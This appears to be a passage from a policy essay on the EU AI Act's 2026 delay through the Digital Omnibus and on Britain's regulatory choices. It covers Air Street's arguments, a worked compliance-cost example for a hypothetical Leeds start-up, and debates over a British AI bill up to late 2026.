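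Capital and market size fit the dates better. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, cites Europe's limited AI industry and financing as reasons to doubt that the EU can match its regulatory power with leadership in technology. It also reports critics' argument that the EU's focus on rules "may deepen industrial weaknesses", which is more plausible than the claim that rules created them.

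Mistral AI, which has more experience than most of building models in Europe, lists bureaucracy and mismatched national rules on employee shares among the obstacles it has faced. Start-ups use shares to attract staff they can't afford to pay in cash. If each country taxes those shares differently, a company hiring in five countries needs five schemes. An opinion article in Fortune (2025) similarly argues that start-ups need less red tape across the single market, and calls the demand to cut AI safeguards "a red herring" promoted by large technology companies.

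The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2024 that barriers between EU countries were equivalent to a tariff of 44% on goods and 110% on services. These figures probably overstate the effect of bad policy, because economists infer them from how little countries trade, and Europeans also trade less because they speak different languages. Even a much smaller barrier would matter to a software company, which can sell in all 50 American states with one product and one legal team.

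Regulation and fragmentation overlap, which makes it hard to say how much each contributes. In *The Constitution of Innovation*, Garicano, Holmström and Petit (2025) argue that the EU has abandoned economic integration for a "defensive, regulation-first approach". But an EU law can also reduce fragmentation. Without the AI Act, a company might have faced different AI laws in several member states. A common law reduces fragmentation less if national authorities enforce it differently.

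Public bureaucracy can slow companies and researchers even without digital laws. For example, Cutler found that applicants to EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing programme, could wait up to six months for access. A reader replied under the essay that, as a doctoral student, they had done the paperwork in a couple of hours and received 200,000 hours of computing time within two weeks. Both accounts may be accurate, because EuroHPC has different procedures for projects of different sizes.

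### What the Digital Omnibus changed

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission published the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital rules. Under the part on AI, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the duties for high-risk systems would begin only after the Commission had confirmed that technical standards and guidance were ready, with final deadlines in December 2027 and August 2028.

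Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal in May 2026 that kept the final deadlines but dropped the movable start, so companies at least know the dates. The official text is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July and published on 24 July. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties for listed high-risk uses would have begun. The legal guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* puts the delay at 16 months for those uses and 12 months for AI in products that other EU laws already cover.

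| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date after the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses on the Act's list | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| First set of bans | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Transparency duties | August 2026 | Unchanged, with a limited exception |
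| Ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | None | December 2026 |

The law firm Steptoe stresses that the amendments do not suspend any duties that already applied. Lawmakers also made the Act stricter in one respect by adding bans on sexual material, which apply from 2 December 2026 according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

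Small companies got some permanent relief. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists simpler documentation for small and medium-sized firms and for "small mid-caps", which are somewhat larger. Lawmakers also removed an overlap between the AI Act and machinery safety rules. A small company selling recruitment software still has to set up a quality management system, but now has until December 2027.

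The official reason for the delay, PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reports, was that negotiators wanted the necessary standards and support measures to be in place first. Companies use technical standards to find out what a phrase like "suitably accurate" requires of a particular product, and the European standards bodies were late in producing them. This supports the February 2024 newsletter's forecast of a long struggle over how to interpret the Act. It doesn't show that the high-risk rules had damaged competitiveness, since those rules had never applied.

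The Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in the same package. Jahangir (2025) reports in *What Is Europe Trying to Achieve With Its Omnibus and Sovereignty Push?* that civil society groups saw the package as a major retreat from people's digital rights, while the Commission called it a simplification. The regulation adopted in July 2026 amends only the AI Act and the EU's aviation safety and machinery laws. It leaves the GDPR unchanged, although the evidence of harm to start-ups is much stronger for the GDPR than for the AI Act.

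In June 2026 the European Commission turned to Europe's shortage of capacity. Its *Strengthening Europe's tech sovereignty* (2026) describes a package for semiconductors, AI, cloud computing and open-source software, including a second Chips Act to support investment in chipmaking. A year earlier, EPICENTER had complained that policymakers were promising to cut bureaucracy while preparing a Digital Fairness Act and a Digital Networks Act.

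## Lessons for Britain, 2023 to 2026

Britain had no AI law when the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI in 2026. In a March 2023 white paper, the Conservative government had set out five principles, including safety and fairness, and asked existing regulators to apply them in their own sectors. *From Turing to Tomorrow* describes this approach as governing the uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. It ranks Britain as less cautious than the EU but more willing than the United States to address risks.

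Chalmers wrote little about this policy under their own name, so most of the argument here comes from Air Street's *Staying the course*. Air Street Press published it less than three months before Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety.

### What Air Street told Britain to avoid

Air Street advised Britain against writing a general AI law or setting up a new regulator to enforce one. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency already knew how to set minimum standards for medical devices, and the Information Commissioner's Office had already investigated facial recognition. Because the number of experts in fields such as medical devices is limited, a new AI regulator would have to poach them from existing regulators.

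The firm was objecting to the European Parliament's draft, which required each member state to name a single authority for the whole AI Act. It feared that health agencies would lose any say over AI in medicine. The final Act mostly avoids this, because the authority that already polices medical devices normally enforces the rules for AI inside them, and financial supervisors do the same for banks. The objection is stronger for recruitment software, which had no product regulator before.

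The essay criticised British policy as well as the EU's. It attacked the powers that the Digital Markets Unit, part of Britain's competition regulator, was seeking over large technology companies, and blamed the planning system for the country's shortage of housing and laboratories.

### Which AI laws the argument rules out

Air Street accepted that Britain might need to "revisit or tighten regulation" as the technology improved, and thought the white paper too optimistic about how well sector regulators could handle liability. It wanted laws that respond to a specific problem once it has appeared, and took the Computer Misuse Act as its model. Parliament passed that law in 1990, after the courts had found that forgery law didn't cover two people who broke into a British Telecom information service.

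That rules out a British copy of the AI Act, as well as the AI ombudsman and AI-specific rights that some campaigners wanted, but it allows a law on liability. Whether it rules out a law covering only the most powerful models is less clear. In another essay from 2023, Air Street Press complained about "hypothetical regulation" and about the Labour opposition's calls to license large language models like nuclear technology. But the firm's 2024 essay on California's bill granted that governments sometimes regulate a technology directly. Benaich also told a House of Lords committee, in evidence that Air Street Press published, that developers should be responsible for "appropriate auditing and testing" before they release a model. This is close to what the AI Act requires of the largest developers.

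Waiting for a problem works when the first case does little damage. The two hackers embarrassed British Telecom, and Parliament had time to respond. If the first case is an attack that shuts hospitals, waiting does much more harm. Air Street pointed out that Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had persuaded OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to give the government early access to their models without legislation. That access was useful, but a company can withdraw from a voluntary agreement when it becomes inconvenient.

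### Procurement, spinouts and computing power

Air Street found nothing in Brussels for Britain to copy, but it did recommend a French policy. In *Real talk*, its response to the March 2024 Budget, Air Street Press told Britain to match the tax breaks and hardware discounts that France was putting together for foreign founders.

Most of its advice was about what the British state buys and funds. Chalmers attended a roundtable at 10 Downing Street in the summer of 2024 on the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, and the firm followed up with a written submission, Air Street Press' *Rediscovering the UK's AI ambition*. It recommended that:

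- departments test start-ups' prototypes against each other in rounds, pay the companies that get through, and give the winner a multi-year contract;
- universities take 1% to 5% of the shares in a new company based on their research, where an official review had allowed up to 10% for software and 25% for life sciences;
- the government reverse its decision to scrap a national supercomputer, and let young companies use public computing capacity after a short application;
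- the government stop investing directly in start-ups after their first large funding round.

The submission left "building regulatory capacity" to other contributors, although the 2023 essay had relied on regulators having enough capacity. It also exaggerated how much public spending start-ups could bid for by citing total government spending of about 45% of GDP, much of which goes on pensions, benefits and salaries. Air Street stood to gain from some of the proposals, such as lighter compliance rules for small venture capital funds.

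Chalmers has kept writing about similar subjects since leaving the firm. In an August 2025 article for UnHerd, they argued that weak institutions can cause British failures. The article is about a research body, the Alan Turing Institute, and makes no claim about the AI Act. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had written to the institute telling it to concentrate on defence and national security. He could not enforce this because ministers don't choose the institute's chief executive or set its strategy, and the law protects the funding decisions of its main funder, a research council. Chalmers blamed governments of the early 2010s for handing science policy to universities and research councils.

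According to Reletter's listing of *Chalmermagne*, Chalmers wrote there about British industrial policy in 2025 and 2026, including Kyle's later plan for the state to take "aggressive" stakes in fast-growing companies. That plan is nearly the opposite of what Air Street advised in 2024. Chalmers also argues there that Britain's technology and climate policies contradict each other, and that only nuclear power can reconcile them.

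### What divergence saves a British start-up

The AI Act covers any provider that sells an AI system in the EU, even if it is based in Britain. It also applies when a system's output is used in the EU, for example when a London employer's software ranks applicants for a job in Dublin. A British provider of a high-risk system must also appoint a representative in the EU, which a French competitor doesn't have to do.

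Take an imaginary start-up in Leeds that sells CV-screening software for €20,000 a year. It has 60 customers in Britain and 20 in the EU, so it earns €1.2 million at home and €400,000 abroad. Suppose that it has no quality management system and must pay €260,000 to set one up, near the middle of the range in the Commission's 2021 study, plus €71,000 a year to maintain it. Spreading the set-up cost over five years gives:

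€260,000 ÷ 5 + €71,000 = €123,000 a year

British policy changes that bill only in some cases:

| Where the start-up sells | Britain has no AI law | Britain copies the AI Act | Britain writes a different law that costs as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain only | €0 | €123,000 | €123,000 |
| Britain and the EU | €123,000 | About €123,000 | Up to €246,000 |

If the start-up sells in both Britain and the EU, it saves almost nothing from Britain having no AI law, because it still needs the quality system for its EU customers. If it sold only in Britain, it would save about 10% of its revenue. If the start-up keeps 75% of each sale after running costs, it needs nine EU customers to cover the €123,000, so a small exporter might give up on the EU.

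The figures are illustrative, and the EU bill won't fall due until December 2027. The zero in the table also leaves out British law that already applies, such as the Equality Act if the software discriminates. But the example gives Air Street's position some support, through an argument the firm did not make. A British law would hurt an exporter most if it were as demanding as the EU's but different from it. An identical law would help less than it seems to, because the company would still have to follow the EU's own procedures unless Britain and the EU agreed to recognise each other's checks.

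Divergence from EU rules helps research less than people often assume, because the AI Act already exempts most testing before a product goes on sale and systems built solely for scientific research. Britain's advantage is in trials with real users, where the EU's rules apply.

British companies also benefit from some EU rules without bearing the compliance costs. A developer that documents a general-purpose model for its EU customers has little reason to withhold that documentation from British customers.

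### Whether the rest of the world has copied the AI Act

If everyone adopts the EU's rules, Britain gains little by writing its own. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this spread of EU rules the "Brussels effect" in 2012. It can happen because companies find it cheaper to follow one strict standard everywhere, or because other governments pass similar laws.

In 2023 an academic quoted in Oxford Sparks' *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* expected companies to adopt the AI Act as a single global standard, and called Britain's decision irrelevant to most of them. So far, not all companies have followed one standard. Apple and Meta released products elsewhere and held them back in the EU, as companies do when separate treatment is cheaper. The prediction is more plausible for the safety testing of large models, because a developer sells much the same model everywhere and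 needs to test it only once. A recruitment software company, by contrast, can do less paperwork for customers outside the EU.

Other governments have borrowed some of the Act's design but little of its strictness. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, sets special duties for "high-impact" systems and requires large foreign companies to appoint a local representative. Its maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly €18,000, whereas a company that breaks the EU's high-risk rules can be fined €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Japan's 2025 law has no fines. Canada's government proposed a law for high-impact systems, but the bill died in January 2025 when Parliament's session ended.

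Air Street doubted in 2023 that such influence was worth much to the EU. It wrote that many countries had modelled data protection laws on the GDPR, but that this had not made the EU richer or more powerful. In May 2025, six months before the Commission proposed to delay the high-risk duties, the Carnegie Endowment warned that the EU's turn towards deregulation could weaken its credibility in setting global norms.

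### Labour's promised bill and the case for a British law

Labour won the July 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the "handful of companies" developing the most powerful models, a much narrower plan than the AI Act. The Centre for European Reform (2024) nonetheless described this as following the EU, and warned that it could prove costly if it put off investors. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* supported a limited first bill alongside better-resourced sector regulators. In evidence to Parliament's human rights committee, one witness complained that the government meant to cover "tomorrow's models, not today's", and so would do nothing about ChatGPT.

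By December 2026 the government had not introduced the bill. Chalmers does not appear to have published a view on it. The 2023 essay's reasoning would count against a licensing scheme, but it doesn't settle whether a short law on testing would be acceptable.

Supporters of legislation want different things. Lord Holmes of Richmond first introduced a private member's bill in November 2023 to create an AI authority that would coordinate existing regulators. In *AI 8 Realities, 8 Billion Reasons to Regulate*, Holmes (2025) argues that regulation is good for innovation and investment, and gives public trust as a reason to legislate.

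The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026) made the fullest case against relying on existing regulators. The committee of MPs and peers heard about software that flags workers for discipline without good reason, and about profiling of prisoners that disproportionately affects Black and minority ethnic people. It found the law "patchy and confused", with no single body to coordinate the regulators, so some victims cannot get redress. It also objected that large developers can pass liability on to the businesses and public bodies that use their systems, although these organisations are often less able to spot a fault.

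Air Street had answered the complaint about gaps by saying that regilators have always adapted as new problems arose. The committee's evidence suggests that they haven't adapted fast enough. The two sides are closer on liability, since Air Street had also doubted that sector regulators could cope, but they disagree about the remedy. In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee's chair, Alex Sobel, called for a single AI regulator. He said that no country had an approach "fit for purpose", and he was not asking for a copy of the AI Act. The Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), from campaigners and academics, asked for a similar bill, with outright bans on uses incompatible with human rights.

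Others favour regulating the models themselves. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie concedes that the case for this in 2024 relied on hypothetical abilities, as Air Street had complained, but argues that this changed when Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of unknown security flaws and the company's owners decided who could use it. In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed powers that the government lacks, including a legal right of access to models and a power to stop dangerous ones, and argued that AI won't spread through the economy unless people trust it.

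Ministers have been slower to commit. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government would not support Sobel's separate bill against superintelligence but was exploring narrower measures. Breese (2026) wrote in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go. In October the government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Smith (2026) in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the clause would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. If Parliament passes the clause, Britain will have some control over models without a dedicated AI law.

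Andy Burnham, the prime minister, wants international principles first. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out his plan of 30 November for a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. It would cover human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and beneficial use. As Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports, there is no timetable for a British AI bill, and the government's reply to the human rights committee on 20 November stressed the role of existing specialist regulators, which leaves the 2023 approach largely in place for now.

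A common standard would spare the Leeds start-up a second set of rules, but it may take a long time to arrive. In September, President Trump told the United Nations that he would resist attempts to rein in AI, hours before Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" at the same meeting, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. The G20 leaders are not due to consider the compact until November 2027, and Burnham has acknowledged that governments may need to introduce safeguards before then.
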